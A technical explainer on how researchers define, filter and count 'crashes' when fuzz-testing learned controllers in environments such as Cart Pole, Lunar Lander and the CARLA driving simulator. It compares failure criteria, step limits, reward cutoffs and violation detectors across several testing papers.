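# Defining and counting crashes when testing learned controllers

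## Controllers, test runs and verdicts

A learned controller, or policy, is a trained model that operates a machine one step at a time. At each step until the run ends, it receives an observation, such as a camera image or a list of speeds and positions, and outputs an action. Learned controllers drive cars, move robots and fly aircraft, many of them only in simulation. To find out how such a model fails, engineers run it from many starting situations and look for bad outcomes. Researchers who propose a new search method usually compare it with older ones by the number of "crashes" or "unique crashes" it finds. That number depends on the controller and also on three rules that people wrote: what counts as a crash, which tests are thrown out as unfair, and when two crashes are the same.

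### A cart, a pole and a run

A popular toy problem in the field is a cart on a track with a pole hinged to its top. The controller has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart. Farama's *Cart Pole* page describes the version in Gymnasium, a widely used library of practice tasks. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. At each step, the controller pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force and receives a reward of 1. The run ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees from vertical, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed.

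The reward is for training. Reinforcement learning is the usual way to produce such a controller. A training program lets the model act, adds up the reward and adjusts the model to raise the total, without anyone writing a rule for when to push left.

A test case specifies where a run starts. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) use four starting values for the cart, with the position anywhere from −0.9 to 0.9 and the pole up to 3 degrees off vertical. The tester changes nothing after the first action. In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) write a test case as a pair, x = (s₀, key), where s₀ is the starting state and the key is a number that determines every random event in the simulation. If the controller picks actions by chance, they make it take its most probable action each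 time. The same test case then always produces the same run.

Not every simulator lets testers control all the randomness in a run. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, know of no way to do so in the driving simulator CARLA, where other vehicles turn in random directions at intersections. The same test case can therefore fail once and pass the next time, so a probability of failure would describe it better than a verdict.

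Running controller p from test case x leaves a record, the trajectory, which Betten and colleagues write as

exec(x, p) = ⟨s₀, a₁, s₁, r₁, a₂, s₂, r₂, …⟩

with a for actions, s for states and r for rewards. For the cart it might begin with a pole leaning slightly right, then a push to the right, then a pole leaning slightly less and a reward of 1, and so on for up to 500 steps.

### The oracle as a function

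Nothing in a trajectory marks it as good or bad. The procedure that does the marking is the test oracle. It applies a failure criterion, TC, which takes a trajectory and returns 0 for a pass or 1 for a fail:

O(x, p) = TC(exec(x, p)) ∈ {0, 1}

A run with O(x, p) = 1 is a crash, whether or not anything hit anything. The word for a physical impact is collision.

The simulator handles exec, but people choose TC, and competent people choose differently even for a cart and a pole. Lin and colleagues fail a run if the pole tips too far or the cart strays too far before step 500. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, treat a falling pole as a normal ending and fail only the runs in which the cart leaves the track, since that could cause damage. So if the pole topples at step 150 with the cart near the centre,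 the run is a crash only under Lin and colleagues' rule.

How much of the trajectory the criterion uses also matters. The final state is enough for the cart, because the run stops at the moment of failure. But a car can run a red light and then park normally, so its final state would not show the failure.

The total reward is readily available, but it is an unreliable verdict because it reflects what the training encouraged, which may not be what people will accept. A car that ignores stop signs arrives sooner, so it scores better if the reward depends on arrival time. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, give a similar case of a simulated spaceship that hits the ground at high speed because its reward put too much weight on landing fast. Zolfagharian and colleagues separate functional faults, in which the run reaches a state that breaks a requirement, from reward faults,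 in which the total reward falls below a threshold. In their highway example, where the car earns reward for keeping above 60 miles per hour, a car that drives safely at 25 has a reward fault but no functional fault.

### Why ordinary programs come with an oracle and controllers do not

Testers of ordinary software can rely on the operating system for part of the verdict. *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989) describes a test of 88 standard Unix programs with streams of random characters. The idea came from noticing that noise on a phone line made such programs crash. When a Unix program aborts, the operating system leaves behind a file named "core", so a short script could look for that file after each run and record a crash. Programs that looped forever also counted as failures. Between 24.5% and 33.3% of the programs crashed or hung,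 depending on the version of Unix.

Miller and colleagues could test the programs without knowing what any of them was for, but only by using what they called a "coarse notion of correctness". A program that printed nonsense and then exited normally counted as a success.

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, calls this kind of check an implicit oracle. It relies on general knowledge, such as the fact that illegal memory access is nearly always an error, and needs no specification of what the program must and must not do.

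A learned controller gives testers very few signs of failure of this kind. It computes an action for any observation, so it will output "push left" or "push right" even when the pole is already lying flat. The program around it exits normally whether the pole stands or falls. Similarly, a driving controller can steer into a wall without any software error. An implicit oracle would still catch a bug in the surrounding code, but testers are looking for bad behavior by the controller. Someone therefore has to define which outcomes are bad and write a check for them.

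The oracle problem is the difficulty of telling right behaviour from wrong, given an input. Barr and colleagues describe it as a bottleneck, because researchers had spent nearly four decades on generating test inputs automatically and much less effort on judging the results. Where no standard is written down or can be derived, a person has to look at each result, which is feasible for 20 runs but not for 100,000. A program that squares numbers should return 9 for 3, but the cart's controller has no single right push at step 40, because many different sequences of pushes keep the pole up. Testers therefore judge outcomes rather than single actions, so they need to define those outcomes.

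### False alarms and misses

An oracle raises a false alarm when it fails an acceptable run and has a miss when it passes an unacceptable one. Both definitions assume there is a correct verdict to compare with. Barr and colleagues describe a hypothetical "ground truth" oracle that always gives this verdict, but concede that nobody can have one except in trivial cases. They call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is acceptable (no misses) and complete if it accepts everything that is acceptable (no false alarms), and note that in general a test oracle cannot be both.

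A check can easily miss a bug by accident. *Perfect Is the Enemy of Test Oracle* (Ibrahimzada and Tekinoglu, 2022) gives the example of a program that should compute |x|·(x+2)·(x−2) and a faulty version in which a misplaced bracket gives |x·(x+2)·(x−2)|. For x = 0.5, the right answer is −1.875, but the faulty program returns 1.875. Suppose a tool runs the faulty program, finds that its output is never negative, and uses that as the check. The faulty program passes. It also passes a second check, that −1 and 1 must give the same output, because both versions have that property. Both checks are true of the faulty program, so neither detects the bug.

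False alarms tend to come from details that everyone takes for granted. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (2022) discusses a warehouse robot whose specification requires that it never hit a wall. An automatic analysis may include the case in which the walls move and hit the robot, and so report that no robot could comply. People reading the same requirement assume that walls don't move. A crash check that detects only contact has the same weakness, because it will count a crash against the robot even when somebody pushes a trolley into the robot.

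### The specification gap

An oracle can work exactly as written and still pass behaviour that nobody wants. The specification gap is the difference between what people want from the controller and what the oracle checks. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) separates two sources of this gap. The first is a requirement gap between what people intend and what they wrote down, caused by omission, ambiguity, conflict or a change of mind. The second is an evaluation gap, where the check accepts a program that breaks even the written requirements. The paper also describes a separate problem, the model gap between the simulated world and the real one. A better oracle does not close that gap, since it cannot show how a controller behaves in rain if the simulator has no rain.

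Burton, Habli and Lawton (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, use the term "semantic gap" for cases where the normal conditions for completely specifying the intended function are missing. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses the same heading for incidents in the United States in which automated vehicles got stuck in wet concrete, hit a pedestrian in a complex situation, and failed to clear the way for emergency vehicles. An oracle that checks for collisions would flag the pedestrian collision but pass the other two incidents. It is easy to add a rule about wet concrete once someone has seen a car sink into it, but people often learn what they wanted only by watching the system do something else. By then they may have used the old oracle for many tests.

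### Where the test cases come from

Random testing, the simplest way to choose test cases, draws them at random from the allowed range and ignores the results of earlier runs. It is the baseline that any cleverer method should beat. If a fraction f of test cases fail, the first failure arrives after 1/f runs on average. The cart controller of Lin and colleagues failed 226 of 100,000 random tests, which implies a wait of about 442 runs, and over 20 repetitions they measured an average of 491.5. A fuzzer is meant to shorten this wait. The name comes from the random-character program of the Unix study. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) describes the modern form as a loop: pick an earlier input from a store, make new inputs from it, run them, apply the oracle, update the store, and repeat until time runs out. A fuzzer for controllers mutates starting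 situations. In MDPFuzz, the tool that Mazouni and Gotlieb re-implemented, each round changes a stored starting state slightly and runs the controller from there. If the oracle labels the run a crash, the tool saves the new state as a finding. Otherwise, it adds the state to the store for further mutation if the run earned less reward than its parent or passed through unfamiliar states. For a fair comparison, each method gets the same amount of time or number of runs.

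The oracle is part of the fuzzing loop, so changing the failure criterion changes which states the fuzzer keeps for mutation and therefore where it searches next. Relabelling the old runs will not show what the fuzzer would have found under the new criterion.

### From runs to failure modes

Testers make several more decisions between running the controller and publishing a result. In an invented example, a wheeled robot has to carry a box across a warehouse to a loading bay. A tester generates 1,000 floor layouts and runs the controller once in each.

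| Where the tester stops | Count | What the tester had to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,000 | Which layouts to try |
| Crashes | 140 | A run fails if the robot touches anything or has not arrived after 500 steps |
| Valid failures | 90 | A crash does not count if shelves sealed off the bay |
| Unique crashes | 30 | Two crashes are the same if the robot ended in the same square metre of floor |
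| Failure modes | 3 | An engineer watched the 30 recordings and sorted them by behaviour |

A valid failure is a crash that happens in a feasible, fair test and is the controller's fault. A unique crash is one that differs, under a stated rule, from every crash already on the list. A failure mode is a group of crashes that share a pattern of behaviour or a cause. The robot might have three failure modes: clipping corners on left turns, freezing in front of shiny floor, and reversing into people.

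All five figures are correct for the same 1,000 runs, but the failure rate depends on which runs are counted. Out of all runs, it is 14%. No controller can pass a layout with a sealed bay, so the 50 discarded crashes were the only impossible tests, and the rate on the remaining 950 runs is about 9.5%. The count of unique crashes is even less fixed, because it depends on the size of the squares. Halving their width might raise the count from 30 to 50 with no change to the robot.

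The ranking of two methods can depend on the stage at which the tester stops counting. Suppose a second method also makes 1,000 runs and finds 80 crashes, 75 valid failures, 40 unique crashes and five failure modes. The first method ranks higher if the tester counts crashes or valid failures, and the second ranks higher if the tester counts unique crashes or failure modes.

Mistakes in the crash rule also affect every later figure. If the robot had delivered 200 of its boxes upside down, on time and without touching anything, those runs would be among the 1,000 but in none of the four counts below it. The later steps can only remove or merge crashes, so they could not add these runs.

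## Crash conditions written into test environments

A practice environment such as Cart Pole signals when a run has ended, but testers usually have to decide which endings are bad. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021), the paper behind the fuzzer of the same name, defines a separate crash condition for each of its test environments.

Pang and colleagues also explain why they did not use a more general check. Testers of image classifiers often search for inconsistent outputs, such as a picture that gets a new label after a tiny change. The equivalent for a driving controller would be a sudden jerk of the steering. To see whether such jerks matter, the researchers ran a controller 1,000 times in the driving simulator CARLA, for 100 frames (ten seconds) each, and forced the steering fully left or right in randomly chosen frames. No runs ended in a collision when 1% of the frames were altered,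 2.3% did when 10% were altered, and 11.5% did when half were altered. Since a controller can recover from a bad action, the researchers decided to look for bad states instead.

The table below gives the crash conditions for eight common environments, with CARLA listed twice because its condition has changed. The newest entries come from *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026), which compares five fuzzers with random testing.

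| Environment and task | A run is a crash if | Kind of condition | Step limit | Rule from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu: steer an aircraft clear of others | it collides with another aircraft | Forbidden state | 100 | Pang and colleagues |
| Cooperative navigation: three agents spread out over landmarks | agents collide with each other | Forbidden state | 100 | Pang and colleagues |
| BipedalWalker: a two-legged robot crosses rough ground | it falls (its head touches the ground) | Forbidden state | 300 | Pang and colleagues |
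| MountainCar: a weak car rocks back and forth to climb a hill | its position is not above 0.5 by the limit | Missed goal | 200 | Kang and colleagues |
| Cart Pole: keep a pole upright on a cart | the pole's angle or the cart's position passes a threshold | Forbidden state | 400 | Mazouni and Gotlieb |
| Lunar Lander: set a spacecraft down on a pad | it leaves the view or crashes into the ground | Forbidden state | 1,000 | Mazouni and Gotlieb |
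| Taxi: fetch and deliver a passenger on a grid | it takes an invalid action or collides | Illegal action or forbidden state | 200 | Mazouni and Gotlieb |
| CARLA, 2021: drive through a town | the car collides with a vehicle or building | Forbidden state | 100 or 200 | Pang and colleagues |
| CARLA, 2026: drive to a destination | the car collides or has not arrived by the limit | Forbidden state or missed goal | 200 | Kang and colleagues |

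Each kind of condition is a different failure criterion TC for a run of at most T steps:

- **Forbidden state:** TC = 1 if any state up to step T belongs to a set F of bad states.
- **Missed goal:** TC = 1 if no state up to step T belongs to a set G of goal states.
- **Illegal action:** TC = 1 if the controller ever picks an action that the task does not allow in the current state.
- **Reward cutoff:** TC = 1 if the total reward r₁ + r₂ + … is at or below a number c.

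Most of the conditions in the table define a crash as entering a forbidden state. Only the MountainCar condition and the 2026 CARLA condition require the controller to reach a goal. None of the conditions is a reward cutoff, though some testers use one.

### Forbidden states

A condition of this kind is easy to defend. Nobody disputes that aircraft should not collide, a simulator can check for collisions at every step, and each crash happens at a definite moment. He, Yang and colleagues (2024) reuse the MDPFuzz paper's environments for their own fuzzer, CureFuzz, in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*. They deliberately restrict CureFuzz to catastrophic failures and ignore runs in which the controller merely performs poorly.

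A controller can often avoid every forbidden state by not doing its job. In cooperative navigation, the three agents start apart and at rest, and the crash condition covers only collisions between them. If all three stay where they are, the run passes, even though none of them has reached a landmark. A walker that stands still for 300 steps also passes, as does a taxi that shuttles between two empty squares for 200 steps while the passenger waits.

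According to the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* page, a Lunar Lander run ends when the lander's body touches the moon, when the lander leaves the view, or when it comes to rest, on the pad or off it. Otherwise the run stops after 1,000 steps. Mazouni and Gotlieb count only leaving the view and crashing into the ground as failures. A lander therefore passes if it hovers above the pad until step 1,000 or settles gently a long way from the pad.

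Lin and colleagues use a stricter rule for the same environment. A run succeeds if the lander comes down safely on the pad and fails if it comes down too fast or outside the pad, so an off-target landing now counts as a crash. As written, the rule doesn't cover the hovering lander, which never comes down. Gross and colleagues suggest an oracle that checks whether the lander has landed without crashing or running out of fuel. The hovering lander fails this check because it hasn't landed.

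Testers also have to decide where the forbidden set begins. Pang and colleagues count a walker as fallen when its head touches the ground. Lin and colleagues count a simulated humanoid robot as fallen when its torso drops below a threshold height. A robot on its knees with its head up would pass the head test but could fail the torso test if the threshold were high enough. Wherever the boundary lies, a run that nearly crosses it still passes, so an aircraft that barely misses another gets the same result as one that never came near it.

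The effect of the choice of forbidden set can be estimated for Cart Pole. As the previous section described, Zolfagharian and colleagues count only a cart that leaves the track as a crash, whereas Lin and colleagues also count a fallen pole. In random tests of their own controller, Zolfagharian and colleagues found an average of 1,789 faults in 5,441 runs, or 33%. They also report that the average run lasted 124 steps out of a possible 200. At most 124/200, or 62%, of the runs can have reached step 200, because a larger share would by itself raise the average above 124. At least 38% of the runs therefore ended early, and all of these would count as crashes under the broader rule. The true share must be higher, since 38% would require every early ending to happen at step 0.

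### Missed goals

A missed-goal condition catches the idle taxi and the hovering lander, because doing nothing no longer counts as success. Its weakness is that it treats lateness as a crash. In MountainCar, the engine is too weak to drive straight up the hill, so the controller has to build momentum by rolling back and forth in the valley. Kang and colleagues pass a run if the car's position exceeds 0.5 within 200 steps. A car that would reach the hilltop at step 201 therefore counts as a crash, although nothing unsafe happened. Because the run stops at step 200, the results don't distinguish this car from one that never left the bottom of the valley.

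Zolfagharian and colleagues use almost the opposite rule for the same task. They built a version of MountainCar with a dangerous left-hand hill, and they count a functional fault if the car crosses the left border. Running out of time is just one way a run can end.

The two rules can disagree in either direction. A car that idles in the valley for 200 steps has crashed by Kang and colleagues' rule but has no functional fault by Zolfagharian and colleagues'. A car that rolls to the left border and then uses the momentum to reach the goal at step 150 passes the first rule, which does not mention the left side, but fails the second at the border. Random testing on MountainCar gave failure rates of 1.1% in the first study and about 13% in the second. Because the studies used different controllers as well as different rules, the gap between these rates is weak evidence about which controller drives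 better.

Whether a timeout should count as a crash depends on the task. It probably should if an emergency vehicle never arrives, but probably not if a delivery robot is one second late. A single step limit cannot distinguish these cases, but a tester could record how late each run was, or at least report timeouts separately from collisions.

### Illegal actions

Taxi is the only environment in the table where an action can itself be a failure. At each step, the controller can move the taxi in one of four directions, pick up the passenger or drop the passenger off. Mazouni and Gotlieb count a run as a failure if the controller takes an invalid action, such as trying to drop off a passenger when the taxi is empty.

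A crash condition based on illegal actions is easy to check, since the tester needs only the current state and the chosen action. It also catches mistakes that don't show in the final state. But it counts a crash when a taxi attempts one illegal drop-off before delivering the passenger correctly, and it misses a taxi that makes only legal moves but never picks anyone up.

Few control tasks have actions that are always wrong in a given state. In Cart Pole, the controller may push left or right whatever the pole is doing. In driving, a hard right turn might be a mistake or might avoid a collision. The forced-steering experiment shows that if testers counted odd-looking steering as a crash, they would record many crashes in runs where the car quickly recovered and hit nothing.

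### Step limits

The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains that without a step limit, a controller could wander in circles forever. But the limit T also affects which runs count as crashes, because it appears in the definitions of forbidden-state and missed-goal conditions. Raising T can increase the number of forbidden-state crashes and reduce the number of missed-goal crashes.

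When a crash means entering a forbidden state, a longer step limit can only add crashes, because the controller has more time to reach such a state. With a 300-step limit, a walker's fall at step 300 counts as a crash, but a walker that would fall at step 301 passes. In Cart Pole, Zolfagharian and colleagues use a limit of 200 steps, Mazouni and Gotlieb use 400, and Lin and colleagues use 500. A cart that drifts slowly sideways and leaves the track at step 450 would count as a crash only under the 500-step limit.

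With a missed-goal condition, a longer time limit can only remove crashes, because late arrivals turn into passes. The 2026 CARLA condition combines both kinds, so a longer limit could raise or lower its crash count. Some cars that had been too slow would now arrive, while others would have time to hit something.

Pang and colleagues choose shorter limits where the state changes quickly, and they suggest that users raise the limit for controllers that are hard to break. This is sensible for finding failures, but it makes crash counts harder to compare because the better controller faces a longer test. For example, they tested two CARLA controllers for 12 hours each, one trained by reinforcement learning with 100 frames per run, and one trained to imitate an expert with 200 frames per run. The fuzzer found an average of 161.7 crashes in the first and 88.0 in the second. The imitator had twice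 as long to crash in each run, so a comparison with equal limits might favour it even more. If the controller with more crashes had been given the longer limit, readers could not have told how much of the difference came from the limit.

Older versions of the library returned one signal, "done", whether a run reached one of the environment's own endings or hit the time limit. Gymnasium reports the first case as "terminated" and the second as "truncated". Truncation means something different in each task. In Cart Pole it is the best possible result, since the pole has stayed up throughout. In MountainCar it means the car has not arrived, and in Lunar Lander it may mean the lander is still hovering. A tester who reads only "done" cannot tell a hovering lander from one that has touched down.

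### Total reward as the verdict

Some testers, including Li, Wan and Özbek (2022) in *AgentFuzz*, judge a run by its total reward instead of using a list of bad states. According to Kang and colleagues, AgentFuzz generates varied starting states, adds up the reward in each run and labels the run a failure if the total is below a preset threshold.

AgentFuzz looks for what Zolfagharian and colleagues call reward faults. Their own tool looks for functional faults, and He and colleagues' CureFuzz likewise doesn't count a low total reward as a crash if nothing catastrophic happened. The same run could therefore be a crash in AgentFuzz and a pass in CureFuzz. CureFuzz uses low rewards only to choose which starting situations to mutate next.

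A reward cutoff can catch failures that a list of forbidden states misses. In Lunar Lander, the Farama Foundation treats a run as a solution if it scores at least 200 points. A safe landing adds 100 points, and each frame in which the main engine fires subtracts 0.3. If the hovering lander fires its main engine in half of the 1,000 frames, it loses 150 points and never receives the landing bonus. It would almost certainly score below 200, so the cutoff would catch this failure, which Mazouni and Gotlieb's condition misses, even if nobody had anticipated hovering.

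When a test judges a run by its reward, every flaw in the reward affects that judgment. The simplest flaw is an omission. In Zolfagharian and colleagues' highway example, a car driving at 110 miles per hour, barely under control, earns the same reward as one driving at 65, so no reward cutoff can separate them.

A penalty for the bad event does not necessarily fix this, because a total lets good steps pay for bad ones. Suppose a car earns 1 point per step for up to 200 steps, a collision costs 50 points and ends the run, and the cutoff is 100. A car that collides at step 180 scores 180 − 50 = 130 and passes. A careful car that waits in traffic for 110 steps, earning nothing, and drives well for the other 90 scores 90 and fails. To make sure that every collision leads to a failing score, the penalty P has to satisfy

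R_max − P ≤ c, or P ≥ R_max − c

where R_max is the most a run can earn before the penalty. Here P would have to be at least 100. The people who designed the reward had no reason to respect this inequality, since they chose the penalty to make training work. A very large penalty might even teach the car that the safest plan is not to move.

Totals also don't distinguish between kinds of failure. In Cart Pole, a run that ends at step 150 has a total of 150 whether the pole fell or the cart left the track. This doesn't matter under Lin and colleagues' rule, because both endings count as failures and requiring the full 500 points gives the same results as applying their thresholds. But Zolfagharian and colleagues count only one of the two endings as a failure, so totals alone aren't enough to apply their rule.

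Someone also has to choose the reward cutoff. Cart Pole has a known maximum, but in many tasks nobody knows how much reward is achievable from a given start, so a fixed cutoff penalises the controller for difficult starting situations. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead compares the controller's reward with the reward earned from the same state by action sequences found through search. This adapts the standard to each situation, although it is still based on reward.

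The best reply to these objections is that the reward is often the only written specification. He, Shi and colleagues (2026) make a version of this argument in *Learning from the Test* for their tool DELTA, which looks for safety failures and, separately, for "optimality bugs", where a second controller earns more reward from the same start. They use the reward as the reference because the controller learned to maximise it. They consider designing a good reward a separate research problem, and say that a user who cares about something else can add it to the reward and rerun the tool. They also point out that poor performance can become dangerous, for instance when a delivery robot keeps choosing congested routes and runs down its battery.

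A score of 200 points is the closest thing Lunar Lander has to an official pass mark. A reward can also cover more than a crash condition does. Pang and colleagues mention that driving models typically lose reward for running red lights and speeding, but their own crash condition for CARLA covers neither.

Comparing a controller's behavior with its training objective shows only whether it learned that objective, so a controller that perfectly learned a wrong objective gets a perfect score. Somebody has to notice that a requirement is missing before adding it to the reward, and by then it would be just as easy to add it to a list of forbidden states, where fast driving can't outweigh it. The list seems the better place for safety requirements. The reward is more useful as a separate measure of how well the controller did its job, which is roughly how DELTA uses it.

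A fuzzer can still depend on the reward when crashes are defined as forbidden states. MDPFuzz guides its search partly towards lower rewards, and Pang and colleagues tell users that they can substitute other crash conditions as long as the bad states bring reasonably low rewards. If a tester adds a rule about red lights in an environment whose reward does not depend on them, the oracle will label violations correctly, but the reward will not guide the search towards those violations.

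### The two CARLA conditions

Pang and colleagues count a CARLA run as a crash if the car collides with another vehicle or a building. The car starts at rest, and they say that the other vehicles will not cause crashes, so the right actions, such as stopping, can always avoid one. A controller that never touches the accelerator would therefore have no crashes, even though it would be useless for driving.

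The condition in Kang and colleagues' 2026 study closes this gap. A run is a crash if the car collides or if it fails to reach its destination within 200 steps, so a parked car fails every test. But the crash count now includes cars that were only slow. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, as in the forced-steering experiment, 200 steps are 20 seconds, and a car at a steady 30 kilometres per hour covers about 170 metres in that time. One long wait at a red light could use up most of it. (Some routes might be too long for any driver, which raises the separate question of whether such tests are fair.)

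Kang and colleagues use "crash" differently from the MDPFuzz paper, although they list it among the works whose CARLA settings they follow. Their controller failed 7.2% of random tests, but that figure includes both collisions and late arrivals, so it is not a collision rate.

Neither condition covers traffic lights. A car that runs every red light and hits nothing passes under the 2021 condition, and also under the 2026 condition if it arrives on time. Running a light could even help a car pass under the 2026 condition, because the steps it saves could keep the car from arriving late.

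The papers' examples make it less clear what the two conditions share. Pang and colleagues name vehicles and buildings as the things a car must not hit, but in the CARLA crash they illustrate in detail, a car drives into a fence after five seconds. In introducing CureFuzz, He and colleagues give a collision with pedestrians as their general example of a driving crash, but they list only vehicles and buildings when they describe what the tool checks in CARLA.

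## How driving simulators detect violations

Both CARLA conditions count collisions, so both depend on the simulator to register them. Researchers who test driving systems usually record other violations too, such as crossing a solid line or stopping for too long. Each breach of a rule counts as one violation, so a run can contain several. Under the usual oracle, a run fails if it contains at least one.

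A simulated drive advances in short steps, and detectors read the state of the simulated world as it runs. *SimADFuzz* (Yang, Zhou and Chen, 2024), a fuzzer for driving systems, runs CARLA at 20 steps per second and has five detectors.

| Violation | What the detector checks | What someone has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | CARLA's collision sensor registers contact with another object | Whether the run stops there |
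| Lane invasion | CARLA's lane sensor registers that the car has crossed a forbidden line, such as a solid one | Which lines count |
| Speeding | The car stays above the road's speed limit for a set time | How long |
| Red light | The car drives through an intersection while its light is red | Where the intersection begins |
| Stuck | The car's speed stays at zero for a set time | How long |

The two timers show how much the violation count depends on the last column. A five-second speeding timer misses a four-second burst, however fast the car is going. A one-minute stuck timer flags a car that waits properly at a 70-second red light, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that congestion can also trigger their stuck timer.

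A tester can also detect collisions by calculating distances instead of using a contact sensor. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) takes the smallest distance between the car and anything else during the run, and counts a collision if it is zero or nearly zero. The result depends on where on each car the distance is measured from, because two 4.5-metre cars touching bumper to bumper have centres 4.5 metres apart. Contact sensors and distance checks can give different results for the same runs, as they did in a replication of MORLOT, a test generator covered in a later section.

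### From a verdict to a margin

A yes-or-no verdict gives a fuzzer little guidance, because a near miss counts the same as any other pass. Signal temporal logic, a notation for rules about quantities that change over time, solves this problem by giving each run a number, called the robustness, as well as a verdict. According to Yang and colleagues, the testing tool LawBreaker uses this notation to measure how far a car's behaviour is from breaking traffic laws.

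Take the rule "always keep the distance above d". If x(t) is the distance to the nearest road user at step t, the rule is

φ = G (x(t) > d)

where G means "at every step". The robustness is the smallest margin in the run:

ρ = min over t of (x(t) − d)

The size of ρ is the margin by which the car kept the rule if ρ is positive, or broke it if ρ is negative. If ρ is zero, the distance was exactly d, and the run fails because the rule requires a distance above d.

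Suppose a car overtakes a cyclist and the distances at six successive steps are 6.0, 4.1, 2.3, 1.4, 1.9 and 3.2 metres.

| Rule | Margins at the six steps (metres) | Robustness | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always above 1.0 m | 5.0, 3.1, 1.3, 0.4, 0.9, 2.2 | 0.4 | Pass |
| Always above 1.5 m | 4.5, 2.6, 0.8, −0.1, 0.4, 1.7 | −0.1 | Crash |

Both rows show the same drive. Raising d by half a metre lowers the robustness of every run by half a metre. The runs keep the same order from safest to most dangerous, but more of them count as crashes. A fuzzer that uses robustness only to rank runs would therefore search the same way under either rule but report different crash totals.

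Rules about reaching something use the largest margin instead of the smallest. For "eventually come within 2 metres of the goal", with g(t) as the distance to the goal, the robustness is the maximum over t of 2 − g(t). The stuck timer combines the two. "Never stand still for a whole minute" means that at every moment, the car moves at some point in the next 60 seconds. With v as speed and 0.1 metres per second as the slowest speed that counts as moving, this gives

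ρ = min over t of ( max over the next 60 seconds of (v − 0.1) )

A car that stands still for the whole minute scores −0.1, and a car that creeps forward once a minute passes.

To require two rules at once, the tester takes the smaller of their robustness values. This always gives the right verdict, because the result is negative if either value is negative. But the values may be in different units, such as metres and metres per second, and then the choice of units determines which rule appears closer to failing. Testers have to rescale the values if they want to use the size of the combined score as well as its sign.

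A score based on the minimum distance also reflects only the worst moment. Yang and colleagues give the example of a car that has to brake twice at a junction, once with a gap of 5 metres and once with a gap of 7. The score keeps only the 5, although two close calls in a row may make the situation more promising for a fuzzer. Yang and colleagues' tool therefore also has a neural network that uses the whole sequence to predict how likely a violation is. *Driving Quality-Guided Fuzzing* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2022) introduced DriveFuzz, a fuzzer that scores driving quality from signs of recklessness such as accelerating too hard. These scores only guide the search, and the detectors still determine what counts as a violation.

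### Lane tolerances and near misses

Lane-keeping tests usually measure the distance between the centre of the car and the centre of the lane. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) counts a run as failed if this distance ever exceeds 2.2 metres. On a lane 4 metres wide, a car 1.8 metres wide touches the line at an offset of 1.1 metres, is a little more than half outside the lane at 2.2 metres, and is completely outside at 2.9 metres.

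Any of the three offsets would be a reasonable limit. Suppose the largest offsets in five runs are 0.6, 1.3, 2.0, 2.4 and 3.0 metres. Counting a crash whenever the car touches the line gives four crashes, using the 2.2-metre limit gives two, and counting one only when the whole car leaves the lane gives one.

Near-miss rules also count some runs without contact as violations. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) tests an emergency-braking scenario in which a pedestrian crosses in front of the car. A run fails if the moving car comes within 1 metre of the pedestrian. In a second scenario, another vehicle cuts in, and a run fails if the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing, drops below 0.5 seconds. A gap of 4 metres closing at 10 metres per second gives 0.4 seconds and a failure, while the same gap closing at 2 metres per second gives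 2 seconds and a pass.

Their search method found an average of 246.8 failures in three hours of emergency-braking tests. A contact sensor would have registered fewer if any of those cars stopped or passed within a metre of the pedestrian without hitting anyone, so readers can't compare the figure with a number of collisions. Counting such near misses as failures is easy to defend, since no one wants a car to pass 30 centimetres from a pedestrian.

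The threshold affects the reliability of the verdicts as well as their number. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that between 1% and 5% of its test cases, depending on how the researchers defined a failing test, sometimes passed and sometimes failed. People can't easily decide where to set the threshold. The same paper notes that developers rely on experts to judge the outcomes of simulated drives, and that these judgements vary with experience and may be unreliable.

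### One total for several kinds of violation

Yang and colleagues ran SimADFuzz and three older fuzzers for six hours each on InterFuser, a learned driving system that ranked second on CARLA's public leaderboard. SimADFuzz found 35 unique violations (4 collisions, 20 lane invasions and 11 stuck cars), compared with 26 for TM-Fuzzer, 18 for DriveFuzz and 3 for AV-Fuzzer.

Only about one in nine of the violations was a collision. One of the four collisions was head-on with a truck, after InterFuser turned too wide. It counts the same in the total as crossing a solid line during a right turn or waiting too long behind a stationary pedestrian. SimADFuzz found nine more violations than TM-Fuzzer. That lead is less than half the number of SimADFuzz's lane invasions, so a different rule about lines could plausibly widen or remove it.

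How runs end also affects the mix of violations recorded. Each simulation lasted up to ten minutes but could stop early if the car hit a vehicle or a pedestrian. The car can't collide again after a collision stops the run, but it keeps driving after it crosses a solid line and can cross another. Yang and colleagues counted violations separately if they were far enough apart in time or place, so one run could add several lane invasions to the total.

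None of the four fuzzers found any speeding or red-light violations. Yang and colleagues attribute this to InterFuser's cautious settings, which include a speed cap of 5 metres per second (18 kilometres per hour). The detectors for these two violations therefore had almost nothing to detect, and the zero counts are weak evidence of how the system would behave at normal speeds.

A total that combines several kinds of violation is useful to an engineer who wants a list of things to fix. Separate counts are more informative for comparing methods, and they let readers apply their own weights.

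### When the detector is wrong

The simulator has bugs of its own. Kim and colleagues found 33 new bugs with DriveFuzz, 30 in the two driving systems under test and three in the CARLA simulator.

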